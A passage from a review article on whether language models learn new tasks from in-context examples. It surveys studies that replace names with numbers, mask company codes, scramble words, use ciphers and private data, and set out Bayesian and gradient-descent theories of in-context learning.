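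Better selection of facts also raised GPT-NeoX's score on ICEWS14 from 0.326 to 0.350, a larger change than replacing names with numbers made for GPT-J.

### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated this comparison of names and numbers on these knowledge graphs with a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models would still do equally well with both. Two later studies provide partial evidence.

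In *Self-Exploring Language Models for Explainable Link Forecasting on Temporal Graphs*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on real networks that identified every participant only by a number. The networks record, for example, who edited which Wikipedia page, which airports had flights between them, and who emailed whom at the energy company Enron. Each prompt listed past contacts, and the model had to predict the next one. The table gives mean reciprocal rank for four of the models and for EdgeBank, a simple rule that predicts contacts that have occurred before.

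| Network | EdgeBank | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.425 | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.759 | 0.714 |
| Reddit | 0.271 | 0.731 | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.674 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.153 | 0.380 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.288 |
| Flights | 0.179 | 0.109 | 0.315 | 0.323 | 0.286 |
| Student messages | 0.202 | 0.364 | 0.390 | 0.422 | 0.355 |
| Enron emails | 0.129 | 0.300 | 0.469 | 0.441 | 0.333 |

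Newer models can forecast from numbers alone, and they usually do much better than EdgeBank. Ding and colleagues left out queries whose answer was not in the prompt, so the models again only had to choose among known candidates. They also did not test a version with names, so the study cannot show whether names would have helped.

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, compared real and altered names using six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The models read a timeline of news and social-media opinion about one of five real events, such as the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States, and then estimated the probability of later developments. The researchers had replaced all the names and moved every date in a timeline by the same number of days, up to 180. Three other language models tried to identify each event, and the researchers revised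 the timeline if any succeeded.

Restoring the real names and dates raised the score for these probability estimates by only 1.0 point on average, on a scale from 0 to 100 where always answering 50% earns 50 points. With altered names, the six models scored between 62.5 and 75.3. A rule based on how often similar events had occurred scored 53.8, and one that looked only at the previous seven days scored 54.2. The earlier work also found that models did better than simple counting and gained little from names.

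However, these timelines are still ordinary text. Even if all the names are invented, a model that reads about a government threatening to ban a foreign-owned app can draw on what it knows about governments, courts and technology companies. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether models remember particular events, whereas an index prompt removes the meaning of the relations as well as the names.

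### Hidden company names

Finance researchers hide company names because a model may already know how the shares performed, which would make its trading look better in a test on past data than it is.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, had models trade Chinese shares using only past prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The models saw real company codes and dates in one version, and arbitrary substitutes in another, masked version. Most of the models traded only in the masked version, so the comparison uses only one model, Step-3.5-Flash. The table gives its median percentage return over test periods of about 43 trading days.

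| Information available | Real codes and dates | Masked codes and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for looking up market data | -2.11 | -1.83 |
| A fixed table of market data | -3.61 | -3.76 |
| Company codes only | -0.16 | 0.00 |

When the model had market data, hiding the names barely changed its returns but considerably changed the reasons it gave. With real codes, it described companies in phrases such as "defensive blue-chip", although nothing in the data described any company. With masked codes, it compared numerical indicators instead. The model evidently used prior knowledge when it could identify the companies. GPT-J could also have done this, and its overall scores would not show it.

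In the last row, the model had no data to replace its prior knowledge. It still traded when it saw real codes but kept all its money in cash when the codes were masked.

Masking is harder when the input is text. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested commercial models from October 2026 on news with company names removed. The models identified the company in 62 to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a matched baseline, because details such as a drug approval or the number of stores often point to one company. A model that performs equally well without names may therefore have inferred them. Models are much less likely to do this with an index prompt. When Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify shares from masked market data, none got more than 3% right on the first guess.

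Names can also make judgements worse. According to *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), GPT-3.5's general impressions of a company interfered with its reading of news headlines, and this harm outweighed any benefit from remembering what had happened to the share price. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) suggests instead that names can provide useful context. For example, job cuts announced on a call with investors can be a sign of deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but of good discipline at a profitable technology firm. Scores based on anonymised transcripts of such calls added no predictive value to scores based on the originals.

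### Tasks in which names matter more

Outside forecasting, hiding names often lowers accuracy. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) replaced names with placeholders in eleven benchmarks, so that every "London" in a text became the same numbered location. The five models tested, most from 2024, were GPT-4o mini, whose size is not public, and four others with 7 to 72 billion weights. The two strongest, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini, lost the most accuracy.

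The effect varied greatly between tasks. Scores changed little on school science questions, but fell by 0.22 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 on RGB, where models answer questions using retrieved documents. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, all five models scored as well as before or better, possibly because the questions no longer contained names associated with false claims.

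The prompt contains the answer in both RGB and the forecasting task, but the results differ. One possible reason for the large loss on RGB is that the software that replaced the names missed up to 9% of them. If it replaced a name in the question but not in the document, the model could no longer connect the two. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem because every entity in their graphs already had its own number. Deußer and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower when they replaced every name with the same word, such as "redacted", which makes it impossible to tell entities apart. A model may therefore need to know which mentions refer to the same thing, even when it does not need to know what that thing is.

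Models from 2026 still depend on names in some tasks. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) replaced the characters' names with two sets of new names in 508 multiple-choice questions about polite remarks with a hostile meaning, but left the dialogue, the plot and the characters' ranks and relationships unchanged. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points of accuracy on average. A fifth, which the researchers had trained for this task, kept its accuracy with both sets.

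## Scrambled words, private data and number-only tasks

Researchers have tested whether models can learn something they don't already know by replacing words in the inputs, using private messages, and building tasks from numbers and invented symbols. Models usually beat chance in these tests, so they learn from demonstrations even when they can't rely on a known answer. But most of the gains are modest, and simple statistical methods do as well or better on many of the tasks that contain no ordinary language.

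### Scrambled reviews

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues also replaced words in the inputs while using "foo" and "bar" as labels. For each prompt, they listed all the words in the inputs, picked a share of them at random and mapped each one to another word from the list. The mapping stayed the same within a prompt, so if "superb" became "waiter" in one review, it became "waiter" in every review in that prompt.

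Small models generally fell to chance once 25 to 50% of the words were replaced. Large models lost accuracy steadily and usually reached chance at 75 to 100%. With every word replaced, code-davinci-002 and the largest PaLM model still beat chance on TREC, which involves classifying questions by type, but on almost no other task.

Wei and colleagues could not explain this exception. It may occur because the first word of a question often indicates its type. If "who" always becomes "carpet", a model can learn that questions beginning with "carpet" go with the label for people, without working out what "carpet" stands for. Film reviews rarely contain such a reliable word in a fixed place.

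### Sameness and meaning

The failure on scrambled reviews does not necessarily conflict with the forecasting experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which GPT-J did as well with numbers as with names. Both tests hide what the items in the prompt are, but if every item has one fixed substitute, a model can still recognize which items are the same, though not which are similar.

To forecast events, a model only needs to recognize when the same name recurs. If team 3 has won most of the recent titles, it is a good guess for the next one, whatever its real name. Classifying a review is different because the query may contain "superb" when the demonstrations contain only "warm" and "funny". A model that has learned what these words mean can connect them because all three express praise. If they are replaced with "carpet", "seven" and "Tuesday", nothing in the prompt connects them, and a word can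 help only if it has already appeared in a demonstration.

Unlike numbers, scrambled words have meanings of their own, which can also mislead a model. The substitutes came from the same set of reviews, so "dull" could replace "superb". The model then has to ignore a strong association, much as it does with flipped labels.

Niu and colleagues used prompts made of random tokens to measure how well models do when they can rely only on which tokens are the same. In one task, a sequence appears twice and the model has to complete the second copy. In another, each input contains one of two signal tokens, which determines the label, and sometimes irrelevant tokens as well. In a third, the model has to copy the token at a certain position, and only the demonstrations show which position. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

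| Task | Pythia, 12 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a repeated sequence of ten tokens | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Give the label for a signal token | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| The same, with ten irrelevant tokens | 66.9 | 71.8 |
| Copy the first of four tokens | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Copy the second of four tokens | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Copy the last of four tokens | 90.1 | 99.1 |

Even the Pythia model with 410 million weights completed 99.3% of the repeated sequences. These sequences are unlikely to appear in any training text, so the models probably did not memorise them. But adding ten irrelevant tokens brought accuracy on the label task closer to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Labelling a fully scrambled review is harder still, since most of its words are irrelevant to the label. The models also largely failed to learn the very simple rule "copy the second token",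 which requires no knowledge of what the tokens mean.

### A cipher that a model could learn

A model that scores poorly on scrambled text may have learned nothing, or it may have learned something but not enough. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of replacing part of a model's vocabulary to distinguish these cases. In the reversible cipher, each replaced token has one fixed substitute that no other token shares. The irreversible cipher replaces the same tokens, but with a randomly chosen substitute at each occurrence.

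Suppose the reversible cipher turns "dull" into "river", "plot" into "chair" and "superb" into "seven". Two short reviews would then look like this:

```
Original:      The acting is dull and the plot is dull.      negative
               The plot is superb.                           positive

Reversible:    The acting is river and the chair is river.   negative
               The chair is seven.                           positive

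Irreversible:  The acting is seven and the lamp is chair.    negative
               The river is lamp.                            positive
```

If the next review is "The music is river", the reversible prompt suggests the label "negative", because "river" has appeared twice, both times in a negative review. In the irreversible prompt, "river" could stand for any of the replaced words. In both versions, the labels keep their normal meaning, and a model can use what it knows about the unchanged words. Only the reversible version has consistent substitutions to learn, so Fang and colleagues treat the difference in accuracy as a measure of task learning.

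To give the models a fair chance, the researchers chose demonstrations that contained the query's replaced words where possible. They swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency in Wikipedia, because models handle rare tokens less well, and did not swap punctuation.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with 20 demonstrations, first for the irreversible cipher and then for the reversible one. Amazon and SST-2 contain reviews. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best of four endings to a description, and in WinoGrande it picks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. Chance accuracy is 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on the others.

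| Dataset (share of vocabulary replaced) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50%) | 58.3 / 63.1 | 69.0 / 73.5 | 67.7 / 72.7 | 70.5 / 74.2 |
| Amazon (60%) | 64.7 / 72.3 | 72.6 / 77.9 | 77.2 / 80.2 | 80.8 / 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 29.7 / 31.9 | 52.8 / 62.3 | 25.9 / 26.1 | 37.1 / 36.6 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 53.7 / 55.5 | 61.3 / 62.5 | 53.4 / 53.1 | 63.5 / 63.5 |

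On reviews, every model did better with the reversible cipher, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the gain varied by model. Gemma 2 gained nothing on either, and OLMo gained 0.2 points on HellaSwag and nothing on WinoGrande. Llama 3.1 gained about two points on both, while Qwen2.5 gained 9.5 on HellaSwag, the largest difference in the table.

The lack of gains is weak evidence against learning from the examples. OLMo was close to chance on both tasks, so it could hardly have benefited from recovering a few words. In WinoGrande, 90% of the vocabulary was also intact, so there was little to decipher.

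The gains on these two datasets are not clear evidence for learning either. In one HellaSwag prompt, a man sits at a piano, and the cipher turns "piano" into "titled" in both the question and the correct ending. A model can match the two without the demonstrations. The irreversible cipher would usually remove the match, because it picks a substitute for each occurrence separately. The reviews are a better test because their possible answers are always "positive" and "negative".

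### What the gap measures

If models learn the substitutions from the prompt, the gap should grow with the number of demonstrations, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B. The next table gives the accuracy of this model and the 70B version on the Amazon reviews.

| Demonstrations | 8B: irreversible | 8B: reversible | Gap | 70B: irreversible | 70B: reversible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 4.7 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
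| 10 | 61.8 | 67.6 | 5.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 64.7 | 72.3 | 7.6 | 77.7 | 82.0 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 72.5 | 82.6 | 10.1 | 82.0 | 85.7 | 3.7 |

The larger model was more accurate with both ciphers, but its gap between them was no larger than the smaller model's. This is surprising, because larger models usually depend more on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. The 70-billion-parameter model may already have been able to judge most reviews from the intact words, which would leave fewer reviews where deciphering could help. That would fit the results with 20 demonstrations, where the reversible cipher removed a similar share of each model's errors, 22% for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. But with 50 demonstrations the shares were 37% and 21%, so the intact words cannot be the whole explanation. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the larger model's gap at 50 demonstrations was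 about two points bigger than the smaller model's.

The gap is evidence that models use consistent substitutions, but it does not show that they decipher the text. In the two-sentence example, a model can learn that "river" goes with "negative" without working out that "river" stands for "dull". This counts as task learning, but of a simpler kind than recovering the original sentence.

Such associations can also mislead. In one actual SST-2 prompt, "Venezuela" replaces "major" in a negative review that likens a film to clothes in need of major alterations. The same replacement appears in the query, a favourable review that mentions a film-maker's major career. A model that had only linked "Venezuela" with the negative label would lean towards the wrong answer.

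Fang and colleagues looked for signs of deciphering inside the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced 30 common words and checked whether the network ranked the original or the substitute higher just before each replacement. With fixed substitutes, the later layers began to rank the substitute higher after it had appeared repeatedly. With random substitutes, the rankings showed no trend. This fits with deciphering, but a model also tends to give a word a higher probability after seeing it several times, whether or not it has deciphered the word.

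Fang and colleagues argue that a cipher makes any task much harder, so the small gaps do not show that models are poor learners. The gap for Llama 3.1 on Amazon reviews was largest when 40 to 60% of the vocabulary was replaced. At higher rates the text became too hard to understand under either cipher, much as Wei and colleagues had found. The gap therefore depends heavily on the design of the test and is not a general measure of how much models learn from examples.

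### Languages in cipher

GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, also struggles when a whole language is disguised. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) swapped the letters of ten languages, including German, Turkish and Hindi, using a fixed key for each. They then asked the model to translate between English and the resulting languages, which it could not have seen in training. Without help, it produced text unrelated to the original, and even with step-by-step instructions it could not undo the cipher.

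The researchers then added three example translations similar to the text, grammar information, and a dictionary entry for each word they could find. Translations into English improved but remained far worse than the model's translations of the undisguised languages. Another language model scored the translations by listing their errors. Only 11.9% of translations into English and 1% of those out of English got better than the worst possible score. The texts were whole paragraphs, and a single critical error was enough for the worst score, so the model may have understood parts of the texts it translated badly.

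Bafna and colleagues found that the example translations helped mainly with particular words and kept the output on topic. The model therefore seems to have used them partly as an extra dictionary. This is learning from the prompt, but once the model has the English words, it can rely on its existing knowledge of sentence structure. Ciphered German is also only partly new to the model, because it keeps German grammar and word use.

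The transformer design itself does not cause the difficulty. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025), a transformer trained specifically on letter ciphers learned new keys from pairs of coded and plain letters in the prompt. There are about 2^88 possible keys, so each one was almost certainly new to the network, although it had trained on exactly this kind of puzzle. It did slightly better than a standard method based on how often each letter occurs in English, and could often decode letters that had not appeared in the prompt.

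### Messages no model had read

Fang and colleagues disguised known tasks because it is hard to show that a task is new to a model. Searching the training data for anything similar is difficult and unreliable, and developers often keep that data secret. Testing models on private data can avoid this problem.

Kossen and colleagues used messages that two of them had sent each other on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the model had to say who wrote each one. They started with the last 151 messages, removed 42 that were only links, meeting notes or similar, and cut the rest to 200 characters. This left 58 messages from one author and 51 from the other. Typical examples are "Sounds good. When are you back again?" and "The vacation is 16 days!"

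No model could know from pre-training which author had written which message, so any accuracy beyond guessing had to come from the examples in the prompt. Always naming the more frequent author would be right about 53% of the time. All the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models except Falcon-7B-Instruct beat the guessing baseline. In the LLaMa-2 family, accuracy rose with the number of examples and with model size.

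This is strong evidence of task learning. However, the models could still read the messages, and they may have learned in pre-training what tends to distinguish one writer from another, such as punctuation, length or tone. They may also have used the subject matter, for example if only one of the two people often arranged meetings. The new information was the link between these features and two particular people.

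The test covers only one pair of authors. The researchers averaged over 500 random selections of messages, which makes the result reliable for these messages but does not show how well models would do with two other people. They kept the messages private, partly to prevent future models from training on them, so others cannot repeat the test with the same data.

### Points above and below a threshold

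Numbers remove even the clues that ordinary language provides. Wei and colleagues gave models lists of numbers and asked them to infer a hidden rule from labelled examples. Each input is a point with N coordinates, all random integers from 1 to 1,000. The rule multiplies each coordinate by a hidden coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

```
total  =  a1 × x1  +  a2 × x2  +  ...  +  aN × xN

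one label if total > t, the other label if total ≤ t
```

Suppose there are two coordinates, the coefficients are 200 and 700, and the threshold is 430,000. The point (200, 800) has a weighted sum of 600,000 and gets the first label. The point (900, 300) has a weighted sum of 390,000 and gets the second, although its coordinates add up to more. Each prompt used a new rule and had 16 examples on each side of the threshold.

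With 16 coordinates, the largest Codex model was right about 69% of the time, 19 percentage points above chance. The smaller Codex models beat chance by at most nine points, which is weak evidence of learning because guessing on only 100 test examples would typically give a score about five points above or below 50%. The largest model still beat chance with 64 coordinates, the most the researchers tried.

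The PaLM results do not support Wei and colleagues' initial claim that this is another ability that emerges with size. All three PaLM models beat chance with up to eight coordinates, and the one with 540 billion weights did little better than the one with 8 billion. Longer inputs would not fit in their prompts, so it is unknown whether size would have mattered with 16 coordinates. The sizes of the Codex models are not public, and the researchers concluded that some other difference between those models may have affected the results.

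Neither family beat a support vector machine, a standard method that fits a boundary between two groups of points. The models also may not have learned the full rule. The coefficients in the published procedure are random positive integers, so larger coordinates always raise the total. A classifier that added up the coordinates without weighting them would match the true rule on about 83% of points, given a suitable cut-off and a threshold near the middle of the range. An accuracy of 69% could therefore come from roughly judging whether the numbers are large.

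This would still be task learning, because the model has to learn from the examples which label goes with large numbers and roughly where the cut-off lies. The coefficients are new, but sorting numbers into high and low is familiar, and Codex's pre-training data, which includes a lot of code, probably contains many examples of classification.

### Tasks in artificial alphabets

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested this kind of learning on a much larger scale, with nine tasks and nearly 1.9 million test predictions per model. The inputs were strings of symbols. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros, and others involved checking a route through a maze or the balance of a vending machine. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all from 2023 or 2024.

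In some prompts, de Wynter replaced the words of the instructions with random ones, so the models could infer the task only from the examples. With many examples, they did as well or nearly as well as they did with proper instructions. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than most earlier studies used.

Simple methods such as decision trees and nearest neighbours, which start with no knowledge of any task, beat the models' average accuracy on half the tasks. The models' accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31%, which suggests that they lack a general method for finding rules.

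The strings were new, but counting zeros and solving mazes are textbook problems that the models had surely met in training. De Wynter therefore also changed how the test strings were generated, so that they differed from the examples while the rule stayed the same. Whether a string has an even number of zeros does not depend on how it was generated, so a model that had learned the rule, or recognised it from training, should not be affected. Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples, and it fell most when the models wrote out their reasoning or used automatically improved instructions. De Wynter concludes that the models learn from statistical regularities in the prompt, which often fail to carry over to different inputs. The study left out models with built-in reasoning, so newer systems may do better.

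## Theory and the statistics of pre-training data

There are two main theories of how training on next-token prediction could lead to in-context learning. In one, the model works out which pre-training tasks best explain the prompt. In the other, it runs a general learning procedure, such as regression, on the demonstrations. Small networks can do either, depending largely on how varied their training tasks were. The evidence on large language models is less direct, because nobody can list all the tasks in their training text.

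### Averaging over known tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that most documents have a common thread. A model that recognises a text as a short biography, for example, can better predict what comes next. It can treat a prompt the same way. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". The examples point to biographies, where a nationality often follows a name, and the model already learned Curie's nationality in pre-training.

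In Bayesian terms, the model's prediction is an average over known tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

```
p( y | prompt )  =  sum over tasks θ of   p( y | θ, prompt ) × p( θ | prompt )

p( θ | prompt )  ∝  p( θ ) × p( prompt | θ )
```

Here y is a possible answer, and θ is a task from pre-training, which Xie and colleagues call a concept. The term p(y | θ, prompt) is the probability of the answer if θ is the right task, and p(θ | prompt) is the task's weight. The second line gives this weight in terms of p(θ), which is how common the task was in pre-training, and p(prompt | θ), which is how probable the prompt is under that task. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the weights still have to be scaled to add up to 1. For a continuous range of tasks, an integral replaces the sum.

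Xie and colleagues proved that with enough demonstrations, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one. The proof assumes that the model already knows the right task, and that this task differs enough from the others to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's unnatural format. The format is unnatural because ordinary text rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They also proved that longer examples reduce errors even when some tasks are hard to tell apart, because the inputs, and not only the labels, provide evidence about the task. This could explain why random labels often do little harm on familiar tasks.

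The theory resembles task recognition, since every task θ comes from pre-training. But if those tasks include both a mapping and its reverse, the way the examples pair inputs with labels affects the weight each task receives. A model could then follow flipped labels, which counts as task learning, without learning any rule that wasn't in its training text.

### How many flipped labels it should take

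Take again a learner that knows only two rules for film reviews, the normal one and its reverse. This time it starts with odds of 99 to 1 against the reverse and treats labels as 80% reliable, so each flipped demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the reverse by 0.8/0.2, or 4:

```
odds in favour of the reversed rule after n flipped demonstrations  =  4^n / 99
```

The table gives the resulting probabilities in per cent. The last column averages the predictions of the two rules, as the Bayesian formula requires.

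| Flipped demonstrations | Reversed rule applies | Next label is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 |
| 3 | 39 | 44 |
| 4 | 72 | 63 |
| 6 | 98 | 79 |
| 8 | 99.8 | 80 |

The reversed rule becomes the more probable one at the fourth demonstration, with odds of 256 to 99. If each demonstration favoured it by only 1.5 to 1, this would take 12 demonstrations. The rule's probability rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, like the S-shaped curves that Bigelow and colleagues measured for personas.

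Levelling off is therefore not a problem in itself. This learner never becomes more than 80% sure of a label, whether the demonstrations use flipped or correct labels. That does not match the results of Kossen and colleagues, who found that certainty levelled off at a lower point with flipped labels than with correct ones.

Other assumptions could remove the conflict. In ordinary text, reversed labels may come mainly from irony and mistakes, so a model may learn the reversed rule only in an unreliable form. If labels under that rule are reversed 65% of the time, the probability the model assigns to a reversed label will not rise above 65%. A model may also allow for the rule changing partway through. If it assigns a 10% chance at every new line that the labels return to normal, it can never assign more than a 90% chance that the next one follows the reversed rule. This would also explain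 why recent demonstrations affect predictions more than early ones.

The network may also only approximate Bayesian inference. Xie and colleagues assume that it fits the pre-training distribution exactly, which is least likely to be true of rare kinds of text such as prompts with flipped labels. Their theorem concerns only which answer is most probable, so a model that favors the flipped label with modest confidence doesn't contradict it. These assumptions are plausible, but a theorist who can choose the prior after seeing the results can fit almost any result, so the account needs independent evidence about the model's prior.

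One such test checks the martingale property. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives "positive" a probability of 70%. If it draws further labels from its own predictions and updates on them, its prediction may rise or fall, but it must still average 70%. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this property and that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. However, the property holds only if the order of the examples carries no information, so the test does not rule out a Bayesian learner that expects the rule to change.

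### Tests on artificial text

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt. When all the training text came from a single concept, extra examples did not help. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, as one would expect if the networks only selected among tasks from their training. But five tasks is very few, and networks trained on thousands behave differently.

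A model can also have the knowledge that a task requires and still not recognise the task from examples. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes small transformers that learned several attributes of each subject from artificial text, where "grammar" tokens indicated the type of attribute. The transformers could recall the facts, but until they were fine-tuned, they failed when a prompt listed only subjects and attributes of one type, without the grammar tokens. Much as in the nationality example, they had to infer from the listed pairs what kind of fact came next.

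### Learning procedures inside a transformer

The other theory begins with what a transformer can compute. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, repeatedly measuring the error on some examples and changing each weight slightly to reduce it. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows that a transformer can carry out this procedure on a much smaller model while reading a prompt. The transformer's own weights stay fixed, and only its internal calculations change.

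The simplest case is linear regression, where the output is the input multiplied by an unknown coefficient, or a sum of several such products. One step of gradient descent, starting from coefficients of zero, gives this prediction:

```
prediction  =  (η / N) × [ y1 × (x1 · x_new)  +  ...  +  yN × (xN · x_new) ]
```

N is the number of demonstrations and η is the step size. x1 · x_new is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds the results. Suppose the demonstrations pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the query is 3. The sum in brackets is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With a step size of 0.4, the prediction is (0.4 / 2) × 30 = 6, which is correct for the rule "double the input". A simplified attention head can compute this sum because it weights information from earlier positions by how well each matches the current one.

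Networks trained on simple regression problems did learn this solution, and deeper ones learned a faster version. Later work disagrees about the exact procedure. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes gradient descent with rescaled steps, while *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the procedure is a second-order method, which also takes account of how the slope of the error changes, rather than gradient descent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea from regression to classification.

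These studies show that transformers can really learn from a prompt, but not that language models learn this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the networks studied were trained only on sequences of inputs and outputs and tested on the same kind of problem. Their training rewarded only learning from examples. A language model trains on ordinary text, which it can often predict by other means.

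Shen and colleagues also compared the theory with real language models. Ordinary gradient descent averages the error over all examples, so their order does not matter, but the order of demonstrations does affect language models. In LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and fine-tuning by gradient descent changed the output probabilities in different ways. The original mathematical construction also requires more than 99.99% of the weights in some parts of the network to be zero, and the share in real models is much lower. This last objection is weaker, because a network could do the same calculation with the information spread over many more weights.

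These results count against the claim that in-context learning in language models is equivalent to gradient descent. They leave open whether the models use some other general learning procedure, perhaps one that gives more weight to recent examples.

### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

If language models rely on pre-training, their accuracy should depend on what the training text contained. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). They chose GPT-J and two smaller models because the training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile and compared the models' accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers with their accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

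The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in per cent and the gap between the two groups in percentage points. In the rows marked "#", that symbol replaced "times" or "plus", so the model had to infer the operation from the demonstrations. For the time conversions, the researchers counted how often the number and the unit appear close together.

| Task | Accuracy, 2 shots | Gap, 2 shots | Accuracy, 16 shots | Gap, 16 shots |
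|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 3.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 39.6 |
| Addition with "#" | 7.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

A model that had learned a general method of multiplication should do about equally well with 23 and 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. Even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the Pile. The exception is converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-J did this perfectly for both common and rare numbers.

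Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Frequent numbers are often small or round, and may be easier to multiply for that reason. The researchers suggest that the growth of the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers with more demonstrations is further evidence of reliance on pre-training, but part of this growth is unavoidable because the gap has more room to grow as accuracy rises. When only 3.1% of answers are right, the gap cannot exceed about 31 points, even if every right answer involves the most frequent numbers.

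Multiplication also has to depend mostly on prior knowledge, because nobody could learn to multiply from two examples. Accuracy rose from 5.4% with no demonstrations to 35.9% with two, but only to 40.9% with 16, as we would expect if the demonstrations mainly show the model what to do and how to answer. The correlation with frequency then suggests that the model's knowledge of multiplication is uneven, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can learn a new rule from demonstrations.

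A model that learns from the prompt could show a similar correlation if it handles rare tokens less well, as Niu and colleagues found with random tokens. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary how often certain numbers appear in the training text while keeping the tasks the same.

The results with "#" are a problem for the idea that models efficiently select the right known task. An ideal Bayesian learner could usually tell addition from multiplication after one example, since 12 # 30 = 42 fits only addition. But with 16 demonstrations, replacing "plus" with "#" lowered GPT-J's accuracy from 88.6% to 26.2%, even though the model could clearly add.

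### Training data that lead to in-context learning

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, did change the training data, though in small networks that classify images. They used handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labelled images, followed by one more to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or look for the same character earlier in the sequence.

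The main test used characters that were not in the training data. Each sequence contained four drawings of each of two characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the networks could find the right answer only from the pairing of images with labels in that sequence. A second test measured memory by having the networks label a character from training that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

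In-context learning appeared only when the training data had two properties also typical of language. The data had to be "bursty", meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence, as a rare name does in a news article. It also had to contain many different characters, and performance improved as their number rose from 100 to 1,600 and again at 12,800. Giving each character several possible labels, much as words have several meanings, helped too.

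These conditions usually made memory worse. Networks did well on both tests only when some characters were much more common than others, following a Zipf distribution:

```
probability of the character with rank r   ∝   1 / r^α
```

The best value of α was about 1, where the second most common character appears half as often as the most common one, and the third appears a third as often. Words in natural languages follow roughly the same pattern. The networks memorised the ten most common characters, while the many rare ones apparently led them to use the sequence to find answers. The best value might differ in another training setup.

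Chan and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the view, which they attributed to Min, Razeghi, Xie and their colleagues, that models may merely draw on examples from training. The networks labelled new characters almost as well as familiar ones, so they must have used the pairs in the prompt. But they had learned their method, finding a similar image and copying its label, by training on sequences in the same format. Pre-training can thus teach a model how to learn new information from a prompt.

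The study also shows that the two kinds of in-context learning need different abilities. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence step by step, never beat chance at labelling new characters. But they did better than transformers in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, where the task was always one of five from training.

### From known tasks to new ones

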